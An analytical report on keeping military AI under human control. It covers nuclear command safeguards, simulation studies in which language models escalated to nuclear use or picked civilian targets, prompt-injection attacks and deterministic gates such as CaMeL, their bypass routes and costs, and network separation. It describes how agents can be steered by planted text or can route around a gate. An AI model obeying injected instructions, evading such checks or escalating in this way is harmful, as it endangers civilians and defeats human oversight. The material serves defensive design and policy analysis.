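The Soviet Union took a different approach. Its leaders feared that a US strike on Moscow would kill everyone able to order retaliation, so they built a command system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

In a crisis, the high command could switch the system on. Sensors then monitored for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and other equipment checked whether the General Staff was still in contact. If the system detected explosions and contact was lost, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

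In the Soviet Perimeter system, silence from the leaders was one of the conditions for releasing nuclear weapons, whereas in the US system the weapons stay where they are if the president gives no order. The equipment that detected whether an attack had occurred also enabled the launch order, and the last safeguard was a small crew with little outside information. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but, according to Hoffman, rejected it.

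Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even after his death need not rush to launch on an uncertain warning. This is a serious argument, since Perimeter gave leaders more time to decide, but it did so by leaving less room for error lower in the chain of command. The argument depends on the sensors and the bunker crew being right in a crisis, with no superior left to correct them.

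### What governments have promised about AI

Law and diplomacy have dealt much more with the decision to launch than with the advice that comes before it. The Biden administration's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) was unusually broad in promising to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision.

Congress put a narrower statement into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the annual act that sets policy for the Pentagon. Under this policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks on messages from command authorities and the requirement for positive human action to carry out a presidential decision. According to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a summary by the campaign group Encode, AI may still support early warning and strategic communications. A false alarm could therefore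 begin in an AI system without breaching the policy.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement matters because China had not said this jointly with the United States before. But it does not define control or provide a way to verify compliance.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 forbids the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft does not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill would, according to Senator Gillibrand's office (2026, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use*).

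Most of the committee's language on AI follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's ban applies to the secretary of defense, though the president decides on a launch. It would stop the Pentagon from building an automatic launcher, but it might not cover a model that ranks the president's options or summarises the evidence of an attack, because a person would still make the decision.

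The ban was also not yet law in early December. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, eight days after a vote to open debate in the Senate had failed, 50 to 46. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In November, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that work on a negotiated text was under way. By early December the talks were in their final stage, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining the bill with a government funding measure, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

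### Advice with minutes left

The codes offer no protection if the president believes a false warning, because he would supply them himself and his order would pass every later check. President Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. In that time he could not examine raw evidence, so he would depend on whoever described the situation and listed the choices.

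In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in such a crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

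Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way to its opponent, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 looked restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline, which is the result most relevant to a president who has six minutes to decide.

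These numbers don't estimate the chance of nuclear war. There were only twenty-one games, and Payne's rules sometimes made a model's action more violent than the model had chosen, to imitate the accidents and confusion of war. The models also played only one another, so the games can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Most importantly, Payne gave the models a leader's authority. An adviser who favours escalation does harm only if a leader follows the advice, and the games had no human leader who might have refused.

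An earlier paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had suggested the same. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. All five models tested tended to escalate, in ways hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

An experiment is still needed in which people play the president, some receive a model's advice while others receive only the sensor reports, and some of the alarms are false. There is good reason to suspect that a model's advice could make a leader more likely to launch, but nobody has measured by how much.

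Even before that experiment is run, a president's briefing could include a report of what the sensor sites have seen, from a person who has not read the model's summary. Officers asked the sites for the same information in 1979 and 1980. If a model both combines the sensor data and writes the briefing, the briefing is no longer an independent second opinion.

### Sagan's objection

Scott Sagan, the political scientist whose studies of nuclear near misses Perrow cited, doubts that adding safeguards always makes a system safer. He made the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and developed it in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Extra safeguards can interact in unplanned ways. They can also hide faults, since a system with a backup keeps running after a part fails, and people who rely on a colleague to check may check less carefully. Finally, they can encourage risk,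 because people who feel protected may work faster or take on more dangerous tasks.

One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States hurriedly turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to give extra warning of an attack. Its operators were running a test tape of a missile launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistakenly reported a missile heading for Florida. The test messages of 1980, which were meant to show that the line worked, are another example of a safety measure causing a false alarm.

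A second check helps less when the same cause can defeat both checks. Suppose each of two checks misses one error in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss about one error in 10,000. If a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as a shared database, both miss about 11 in 10,000. That is still fewer than the 100 that one check would miss alone.

Separating advice from release removes a connection. An extra radar creates another source of false alarms, but a warning computer without launch codes has one fewer way to cause harm. A faulty lock usually leaves the weapon unusable. That won't start a war by accident, but it could prevent a genuine order from being carried out, which is why commanders resisted locks.

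This reply seems right about interaction but weaker on Sagan's other two points. Codes and locks can hide a fault in the warning system, because a false alarm that ends harmlessly is easy to forget. The Senate draft would partly remedy this by having the Pentagon record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a repository. Separation also does not prevent overconfidence. Officials who are sure that a human will always decide may put AI into warning and planning more quickly, and so weaken the advice that human depends on.

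### Missile flight times and conventional strikes

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 12 or less. Suppose, for illustration, that detecting the attack, assessing it and reaching the president take eight minutes, that sending the order and launching take another five, and that US missiles must be clear of their silos two minutes before impact. The president then has 15 minutes to decide about the missile from Russia. If the submarine's missile takes 12 minutes, the president has no time to decide, because the other steps and the two-minute margin already add up to 15.

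If authentication takes one of those minutes, abolishing it would give the president 16 minutes in the first case and still leave a two-minute shortfall in the second. The codes therefore add very little time. The pressure comes from wanting to launch vulnerable land-based missiles before they are hit, but the United States also has submarines at sea that can retaliate much later. Because of those submarines, some analysts would take the land-based missiles off high alert.

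Part of this arrangement would transfer to conventional strikes quite easily. A targeting model can run without the credentials needed to order a weapon's release, and the person who holds them can enter them by hand. At 400 targets a day, roughly the pace of the first month of the Iran war, having two people spend one minute authenticating each order would take about 13 person-hours a day, while spending 15 minutes examining the evidence for each target would take 100 person-hours.

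Requiring a person to enter a code would stop software from releasing a weapon by itself, but it would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, which people with proper authority approved. Entering a code 400 times a day can also become as automatic as clicking "accept". Nuclear crews don't face this problem, because in practice they never receive a real launch order.

Models also make errors that a credential can't detect. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts in which three language models chose conventional targets. The most cautious model chose an average of 0.90 civilian targets per simulation, and the least cautious chose 3.47. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These were unmodified commercial models, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how versions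 adapted for military use would behave. Still, a commander who relied on such a model might get worse advice late in a campaign than at the start, and the codes used to release the weapons would still be valid.

US law is also looser for conventional weapons. The Senate draft bans AI from the nuclear decision outright, but bans its use in lethal force only when that use is "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026). The Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons uses the same standard, and senior officials can waive its review process for an urgent military need. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that the Senate draft does not directly address that waiver.

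The Coons-Reed bill would also exempt supervised systems that stop sudden or massed attacks by firing at equipment, such as incoming missiles, because there may be no time for a person to approve each shot. A planned strike on a building does allow time for approval. For these strikes, the most useful NORAD practice to borrow is the call to the sensor sites. Before a fixed target goes to the person with release authority, someone would have to confirm it using a source other than the database it came from. In Minab, the 2018 satellite image of the football pitch would have been enough reason to question the target.

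## Restricting a model to defined actions: software gates and fire-mission messages

An authentication code shows who gave an order but doesn't limit what the order contains. Artillery units set those limits by requiring people to request fire in a fixed format, and software engineers now propose something similar for AI models.

### The call for fire

An observer who wants artillery or mortar fire sends a call for fire, a short radio message with six elements. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a handout for student officers, lists them: who is calling, the type of mission, the target's location, its description, the method of engagement, and the method of fire and control. The observer sends these in three transmissions. After each one, the fire direction center, which works out the settings for the guns, reads it back.

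The form also fixes how precise each element must be. A grid location has six digits, which locate the target to within 100 metres. If friendly troops are within 600 metres of where a shell or mortar round should land, the observer adds "danger close". The center then takes extra precautions, but the mission can still go ahead.

The handout describes the message as "a request, not an order". The center chooses the firing unit, the number of rounds and the ammunition, and tells the observer about any changes.

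Reading a message back catches a misheard digit, but not an observer's mistake about what he is looking at. If he mistakes farm lorries for army trucks, the center will still repeat "five trucks". None of the message's six elements is for doubt about what the target is, though he can express doubt about its location by asking to "adjust fire". One gun then fires single rounds, and he corrects them until they land close enough. This takes time, so the enemy may leave or take cover before the main volley.

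Allied armies agreed on common procedures for these calls, and a U.S. Marine Corps manual implements them. Computers then made the forms stricter. TACFIRE, an early U.S. Army system for directing artillery, received most of its information through 90 message templates. An operator filled in a template, and if the format was right, the computer entered the data automatically. A template leaves out anything that has no field, such as a remark that the trucks might be civilian, and it makes a wrong entry look as orderly as a correct one.

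### Cursor on Target

Military systems built by different companies often can't read one another's messages. Cursor on Target, a format from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, deals with this by reducing what they exchange to a small common core: what something is, where it was and when. Miller and Winkowski explain in *Loose Couplers as an Information Design Strategy* that the same short message can report a friendly unit's position, a fleeting target or a mayday call.

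They favour numbers and fixed lists, because a receiver can quickly check whether a number is in range or a word is on a list. They avoid deeply nested structures. Every extra choice in a format adds development time, testing and chances for error, and committees tend to add choices to settle disagreements.

Systems can attach extra detail in a separate block without changing the core. This is convenient for engineers but makes the format harder to use as a safeguard. A checker that reads only the what, when and where would let the attached detail through unread, so it would have to reject any attachment it does not recognise.

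Miller and Winkowski call such a format a "loose coupler", in the engineering sense. They want to spread information with little effort, but weapon systems can also read a position report in a common format. The format therefore shortens the path from sensor to weapon unless something checks the report on the way. They note that Cursor on Target works among trusted peers with shared goals. A language model that reads captured documents is not quite such a peer, because text written by an enemy can influence what it sends.

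### How a software gate works

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so someone who plants an instruction in the material can sometimes change what the model does. This is called prompt injection. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that training can make prompt injection rarer but can't rule it out, because nothing in the text proves where each part came from. They had scientific work in mind rather than weapons. They propose treating the model as untrusted and putting what they call a Command Gate between it and its tools.

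The gate rests on a "finite action calculus", which they write as

*F* = (*A*, *T*, *P*, *σ*).

*A* is a finite list of action types, such as "send email". *T* sets the type of each parameter, so that a date field accepts only dates. *P* is the set of policy predicates, which are rules that are either true or false of a proposed action. The function *σ* takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns one of two answers:

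*σ* : *A* × *T* × Context → {allow, deny}.

The model proposes an action by choosing a type from the list and filling in the fields. A checker then evaluates *σ*, using context such as who is asking and how sensitive the data is. The checker is a deterministic program with no language model in it, so the same inputs always give the same answer. If the answer is "allow", a trusted adapter translates the action into a command for the tool. The model never writes that command. A log records what happened.

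In one example, an AI research assistant is allowed to read documents and send emails. The gate blocks any email that contains confidential material unless a separate "declassify" action has come first. A hidden instruction in a document may lead the model to propose sending a password, but it can't affect the gate's decision, because the gate doesn't interpret the document's prose.

Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem. It assumes that the checker is deterministic, contains no language model, has no bugs, and checks every action before it happens. Under those conditions, no output from the model can cause an action that is missing from the list or that *σ* denies. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the theorem is useful mainly because engineers can use its assumptions to find ways the guarantee could fail. For example, a model might have to use the gate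 to nominate a target but also be able to place markers on a shared map. If a strike team treats those markers as nominations, the model can bypass the gate, and the theorem no longer applies.

The guarantee covers authorisation, meaning whether the rules permit an action. Bhattarai and Vu say it does not cover safety in general, since someone who is allowed to send emails can still send a harmful one.

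### A target nomination

A typed action for nominating a target could have five fields. The limits below are invented for illustration.

| Field | What it may contain | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One entry from a fixed list, such as "radar" or "command post" | The rules of engagement allow attacks on this type |
| Location | Coordinates and a margin of error | Inside the area of operations, with an error of 10 metres or less |
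| Age of evidence | Time since the newest image or report | At most 30 days for a building, 10 minutes for a vehicle |
| Protected-site check | Distance to the nearest site on the no-strike list | At least 200 metres |
| Expiry | When the nomination lapses | No more than 24 hours ahead |

The gate returns "allow" only if all five rules hold. Even then, the adapter, which has no connection to a weapon, only places the nomination in the queue for legal review and approval.

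The gate should also get the facts itself wherever it can. It can read the date from the image file's record and look up the no-strike list directly. If the model supplied those values, the gate could check only that they were acceptable, not that they were true.

Suppose the model now makes two proposals.

| Field | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Command post | Command post |
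| Location | Inside the area, error of 5 metres | Inside the area, error of 5 metres |
| Age of evidence | 14 months | 6 days |
| Nearest protected site | 650 metres | 480 metres |
| Expiry | In 12 hours | In 12 hours |
| Gate's answer | Deny: evidence too old | Allow |

The building in proposal A may well be a command post, but the gate rejects the proposal until someone supplies newer evidence. The building in proposal B is a clinic that opened last month and is not yet on the no-strike list. The model detected vehicles outside and an aerial on the roof, and misidentified the clinic as a command post. The gate permits "command post" as an entry and has no rule that checks whether the building is one.

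A stricter gate might require evidence from two different sensors. That would catch some mistakes, but a drone and a satellite could both show the same vehicles and aerial, and so support the same wrong conclusion. The format limits what the model can request, but someone still has to look at the building to judge whether the request is right.

The rule that stops proposal A is still worth having because it can hold back a nomination, which the alerts before the Minab strike could not do. But staff in a hurry could satisfy the rule by attaching a recent image that nobody had examined, since an image's date shows only when it was taken.

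Tests on office software suggest that errors like proposal B are common among the errors that get past a gate. *Bounded Agents* (2026) examines a system that limits what AI agents may do on behalf of others. In 14 of the cases it analyses (78%), the harmful action was of the same type as the action the task required. A rule that checks only the type of action can't distinguish a correct change to a payment from a fraudulent one.

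### What restrictions cost in completed tasks

The best-studied design of this general kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It uses two language models. A planning model sees the user's request but not the outside material, and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the outside material but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against any rules before each use of a tool. The outside material can determine which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, but it can't add a step.

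Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the performance loss in the original tests as comparatively modest, but they found a larger one in their own tests. They gave 112 industrial maintenance tasks to teams of agents, where one agent assigned work to four specialists. Wrapping each agent in CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five language models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

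Most of the failures came from fixing the plan before seeing the data. A CaMeL agent can only follow the paths its plan already contains, so it cannot take another step when it finds something unexpected, as an unrestricted agent can. In other cases, a specialist could not find data for the machine or dates requested and returned data for something similar, and the plan continued with it. In targeting, the equivalent would be asking for an image of one building and receiving an image of its neighbour. A typed reply would help, since a checker could compare the location requested with the one returned.

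Results also vary a good deal with the set-up. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw, though none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. SecureClaw's developers had adapted CaMeL to their test and had an interest in the outcome, so the figure for CaMeL may be too low. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that they first had to describe the format of every tool's output, because a planner without access to the data needs that information in advance. This would take a lot of work for armed forces with old and poorly documented databases.

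A less rigid design may lead to a smaller loss. *Bounded Agents* reports a loss of 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some actions that its rules would otherwise have blocked. This figure doesn't include the time a real person would take to approve an action, because the simulated person answers at once.

In return, far fewer attacks succeeded. In a second test, built from office, banking and travel tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of the five language models. CaMeL cut the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In all the attacks that still succeeded, one agent had passed outside text to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent treated it as trusted. When the researchers made agents send instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded. A gate around each model is therefore not enough when models give one another work.

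The benefit was smallest for the best models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without any protection, so on these figures CaMeL reduced the number of tasks it completed without making it more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against giving this result too much weight, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large competition had some success against every leading model. A military would need protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and an enemy state has more time and motive to devise them than benchmark designers do.

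The theorem's assumption that the checker has no bugs is also hard to meet. Garby, Gordon and Sands, who developed a formal language for such agents in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), found that CaMeL's interpreter can label a variable as trusted even when an untrusted condition decides its value. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their improved version has the same fault.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the two models protects the sequence of steps, but not necessarily the values that pass through them. An enemy who can't make the system add a strike might still be able to change the coordinates in a nomination already in the plan.

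All of these tests involved civilian work, so their percentages do not apply directly to targeting. Restrictions may reduce performance less in targeting than in office work, because staff already use forms for much of it. They may also reduce it more, because the situation changes during the work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences against prompt injection in changing environments. Most had kept task completion above 50% on AgentDojo, an older and more static benchmark, but in the new test every defended GPT-4o agent did much worse than GPT-4o without a defence.

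### Rules about order

A gate that checks one action at a time can miss a rule about the whole plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which comes partly from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives a computer-security example in which the incident response team must give approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after hours of work.

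CaMeLoT checks the plan before anything runs. It turns the plan into a map of every state the program could reach, then uses a standard program called a model checker to test the map against rules in temporal logic, which can express "always", "eventually" and "until". A rule for targeting might read

**A**[¬*strike request* **U** *legal review*].

**A** means "on every path", ¬ means "not", and **U** means "until". The rule therefore forbids a strike request before a legal review on any path through the plan. It also rejects a plan with no review at all. When a plan fails, the checker returns the path that broke the rule, which the planning model can use to repair the plan.

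This extra layer may block some safe plans, because CaMeLoT keeps the map finite by letting each loop in the plan run any number of times, including numbers that could never occur. The rule ensures only that a legal review comes first, so a careless review would satisfy it.

### Which fields a model can fill

A format can also exclude the questions a model answers badly. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions they wrote based on US military texts about the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Each question had three possible answers, and average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%.

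The stronger models did well on fixed rules, such as the limits on a particular mission or the conditions under which a weapon may fire. They did worse on the treatment of prisoners and on moral reasoning. Johns and colleagues conclude that models are more reliable at identifying the facts of a situation than at weighing values, such as when judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

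This suggests that a model should fill in fields for facts, with a link to the source of each, but have no field for declaring an attack proportionate. The evidence that models can fill in the factual fields correctly is weaker than their scores imply. Models did well on questions about positive identification, but those questions describe a situation in words and test whether the model can pick the rule that applies. A model that picks the right rule could still mistake a clinic for a command post.

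Most of the models tested were small or are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. Even the top-scoring model got about 24 of 519 answers wrong. Johns and colleagues caution that the test leaves out deception, uncertain sensors and long chains of decisions, so a high score doesn't show that a model is ready to act by itself.

Six of the models also refused some questions (at most 1.7%), sometimes apparently because of words like "engage". Johns and colleagues count each refusal as a failure because the officer has to carry on without help. In a typed system, a refusal is easier to handle if the list of actions includes one for it, such as "unable to assess". Without one, other software might take the missing answer to mean there is no objection.

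Johns and colleagues also propose training small models to flag breaches of military rules in larger models' plans. Bhattarai and Vu would object that a model that reads the same text can be fooled in the same way. The two proposals can work together if the small model is allowed to stop a nomination or refer it to a person, but not to approve one that the fixed rules deny. The fixed rules then still apply even if the small model is fooled.

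### A Brazilian design

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) applies some of these ideas to a whole military. The researchers, at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, describe a coordinating agent that divides a commander's request among specialised agents, each limited to the tools and data its role requires. Any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems must pass a human-approval gate.

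The agents may gather and combine data on maintenance or spending in administrative work, but in combat they may only raise alerts and make suggestions. The design excludes autonomous attacks and requires the system to trace each instruction to an authenticated source in the chain of command.

So far this is a concept without a prototype. Braga and colleagues restrict what each agent can reach, but unlike the Command Gate, their design has no list of permitted recommendations and no program to check them. A person checks them instead, and may come to approve everything. If proposals had to pass through a typed form before reaching that person, the form would remove the stale and out-of-area ones and leave more time for the rest.

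Braga and colleagues propose to measure the burden of human oversight in a simulated exercise, recording how long approval takes and how often people override the agents. A low override rate would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the advice was good or that the officers were inattentive. Planting some wrong recommendations in the exercise would help distinguish the two.

### The pressure to widen the list

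The check should take almost no time. Bhattarai and Vu aim for a median of less than 50 milliseconds per decision but have not measured the actual time. At 50 milliseconds each, checking the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly process would take just over four minutes of computer time.

People would spend far longer on the gate's mistakes. Bhattarai and Vu would accept a gate that wrongly blocks up to 5% of legitimate actions. If all 5,000 daily proposals were legitimate, the gate could wrongly reject 250 of them, and reviewing those for 15 minutes each would take more than 62 person-hours. Some of the targets would move before anyone reviewed the rejections.

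A fixed list of actions can also leave out a useful one, which no timing test would show. Suppose a model is watching a convoy and detects signs that the drivers want to surrender. If its list contains only "nominate", "keep watching" and "drop", it can't propose calling them on the radio. Nobody can list everything that might be useful in a war, whereas engineers can write exact limits for an AI pilot's flight commands because they know what the aircraft can withstand.

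Bhattarai and Vu reply that whoever deploys the system can add any legitimate action to the list. That is true, but each addition needs its own fields and rules, and writing good ones takes time. It is quicker to add an action called "other" or to raise the permitted age of evidence from 30 days to a year. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could also waive such a limit. After enough of these changes, the gate would still run but would hardly ever deny anything.

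Garby, Gordon and Sands faced a milder version of this problem when they tested their own agent on banking tasks and had to weaken its defences for some classes of task. In their language, the programmer must mark each place where the defences are weakened, so that a reviewer can find it. A military gate could mark exceptions in the same way, and record who asked for each one and when it expires.

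An open-ended "refer to an officer" action, with a field for free text, would do relatively little damage. The adapter would send that text only to a screen, never to other software or another model. The model could report the convoy's apparent surrender in its own words, and an officer could pick up the radio. The officer would still have to judge whether the report was true, and a well-written false report might be convincing.

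## Dividing analysis networks from weapon networks

A software gate protects only the route that runs through it, and the shared map in the earlier example was a way around the gate. Separating the analysis network from the weapon network removes most such routes at once. Analysts and their models work on one network, the fire-control computers that direct weapons run on the other, and engineers have only one connection between them to defend.

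### How data crosses the gap

Ross Arnold's *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks* (2016) compares ways to move data between the two for the US Army, which was considering how to bring logistics data from unclassified networks into battlefield software on classified ones. Often, someone copies the data onto a disc and loads it on the other side. Arnold calls this "swivel-chair" method slow, insecure and prone to error. Moving data from classified to unclassified networks takes even longer, because a security officer must review it first and, according to anecdotal evidence, tends to hold it back when in doubt.

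A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. In a common design, a fibre-optic cable has a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back without extra hardware. Much network software is designed for the receiver to confirm what arrived and ask again for anything missing. A small computer on the sending side therefore supplies the confirmations, and another on the receiving side opens a new connection to the destination.

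A cross-domain guard combines hardware and software to inspect each message and release only what its rules permit. It filters more strictly than an ordinary firewall and goes through more testing. Owl Cyber Defense's vendor guide *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* explains that a fixed-format message passes through a series of filters, each with one job. Documents and images are harder to filter, so the guard breaks them into simpler parts and filters those, according to the company's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*. The guard can then build a new file from the parts that passed, leaving behind anything an attacker hid in the original. Many guards also contain diodes.

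Armed forces use data diodes, which pass data in only one direction, mainly to protect secrets. A diode pointing from an unclassified network to a classified one lets reports in and stops secrets from leaking out. For a weapon network, the greater danger is what comes in. A diode pointing from the analysis network to the weapons carries a false target as readily as a true one. It still helps, because an intruder or misbehaving AI agent on the analysis network gets no replies, so it can't log in to the weapon network, explore it or learn whether an attempt worked. If the diode points the other way, analysts can see the weapons' status, but a person has to enter every target nomination by hand.

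Guards and diodes also tend to sit between networks with different levels of secrecy. An analysis network and a fire-control network may both be secret, with only ordinary routers between them. In that case, a military would have to add the firebreak on purpose.

### A nomination on its way to the guns

Armed forces rarely publish how targets reach their fire-control computers, but the known devices suggest a possible route. In the earlier example, a model mistook a clinic for a command post. The clinic's nomination as a target could pass the software gate, and a lawyer and a commander who saw the same vehicles and aerial as the model could then approve it.

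The filtering and review steps below draw partly on ISSE, a guard that the US Air Force uses. CSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored information centre on cybersecurity, says that ISSE moves a flagged file from the transfer queue to a reviewer's inbox. The rest of the route is illustrative.

| Stage | Check | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the analysis network | The approving officer signs the message electronically | A nomination that nobody approved |
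| Entering the guard | The guard ends the network connection and keeps only the message | Commands hidden in the network traffic |
| Filtering | Software checks the signature, file type, secrecy markings, structure and signs of malware | An altered, mislabelled or infected file |
| Human review | A reviewer opens anything the filters flagged | A suspicious attachment |
| Rebuilding | The guard writes a new message from the permitted fields | Hidden text and extra data |
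| Crossing | A diode carries the message one way | Any login or query from the analysis side |
| Arrival | Fire-control software checks the message number and expiry time, then queues the message for a person | A lapsed nomination |

The nomination of the clinic as a target passes every check because it has a valid signature, the right format and a recent date, and no filter compares the nomination with the actual building. The firebreak would have stopped a model from sending a target that no officer had signed for, or an intruder from changing the coordinates in transit, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the officers share.

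The crossing is still a good place to look for such mistakes, because the message has to stop there anyway. An officer on the weapons side could compare the location with an image from outside the analysis network, much as NORAD's officers called the sensor sites.

Few figures for these delays are public. Arnold describes a cable designed to carry soldiers' positions from unclassified radios to classified devices, which passes an update every 20 to 30 seconds. The guard in a system called CENTAUR could handle compressed files about every five minutes. Arnold found no performance figures for ISSE or for Radiant Mercury, a guard with many military users. These numbers are at least ten years old, so current equipment is probably faster, but waiting for a human reviewer could take much longer than either of these delays.

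A five-minute delay would add only 2% to the 4.2-hour strike cycle in the earlier example. Capacity could be a bigger problem, because one file every five minutes is 288 a day, fewer than the 340 to 430 targets a day in the first month of the Iran war. Short fixed-format messages should pass much faster than compressed files. Staff could also put many nominations in one file, but one suspicious item would then hold up the whole batch.

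### OpenAI's cloud-only condition

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a separation based on where the models run. They stay in cloud data centres, and OpenAI does not supply them for edge devices, which are computers in the field, including those inside weapons. The company argues that its models therefore can't power fully autonomous weapons, which "would require edge deployment".

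This claim has a sound technical basis. A drone that needs a distant data centre for every decision becomes useless when an enemy jams its radio link, so a weapon meant to operate independently must carry its own software. Keeping the models in the cloud also lets OpenAI run and update classifiers (programs that look for forbidden uses), which would be difficult inside a missile.

A weapon needs very little contact with the model that chose its target. A data centre can send the coordinates once, and a missile with ordinary guidance can reach them without further contact. Distance doesn't add a useful delay either, because light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel through 11,000 kilometres of optical fibre, roughly the distance from Virginia to the Persian Gulf.

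*Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, an article in The Atlantic, cites a source familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had rejected a similar compromise for this reason. The company saw the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient", because drone networks can now include cloud data centres. It also expected the military to keep drones connected to the most powerful models whenever possible. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that summarised the article, adds that a Pentagon cloud programme aims partly to move computing closer to the fighting. The source saw "a distinction without much difference" between a model that makes battlefield decisions in Virginia and one that does so in the war zone.

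The contract's wording permits more than OpenAI's public promise does. OpenAI says nobody may use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The published clause forbids using it to "independently direct" such weapons, and only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract applies those laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later change could not loosen the terms. This protection is useful, but it also preserves any ambiguity in those laws and policies.

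Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the word "direct" needs clarification. She expects OpenAI to accept its models as part of an autonomous weapons system. She points to a Pentagon drone-swarm trial that involved the company's open-source models, apparently to turn spoken commands into digital ones. Users can download these models and run them on their own computers, so a cloud-only condition in a separate agreement would not keep them off edge devices.

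OpenAI has other safeguards, including staff with security clearances who work with the government. Outsiders cannot judge how well these would work, because neither side has published the full contract. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) notes that the two sides negotiated the safeguards quickly and in private, without oversight from Congress. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with AI companies, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The pages include OpenAI's classified agreement, but officials had blacked out all the text under its heading on testing and refining models for military missions.

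An earlier document in the same set called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that the company rejected the phrase. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted that. The dispute matters because refusal is one of the few safeguards that can stop a request to a cloud model, wherever the answer would go.

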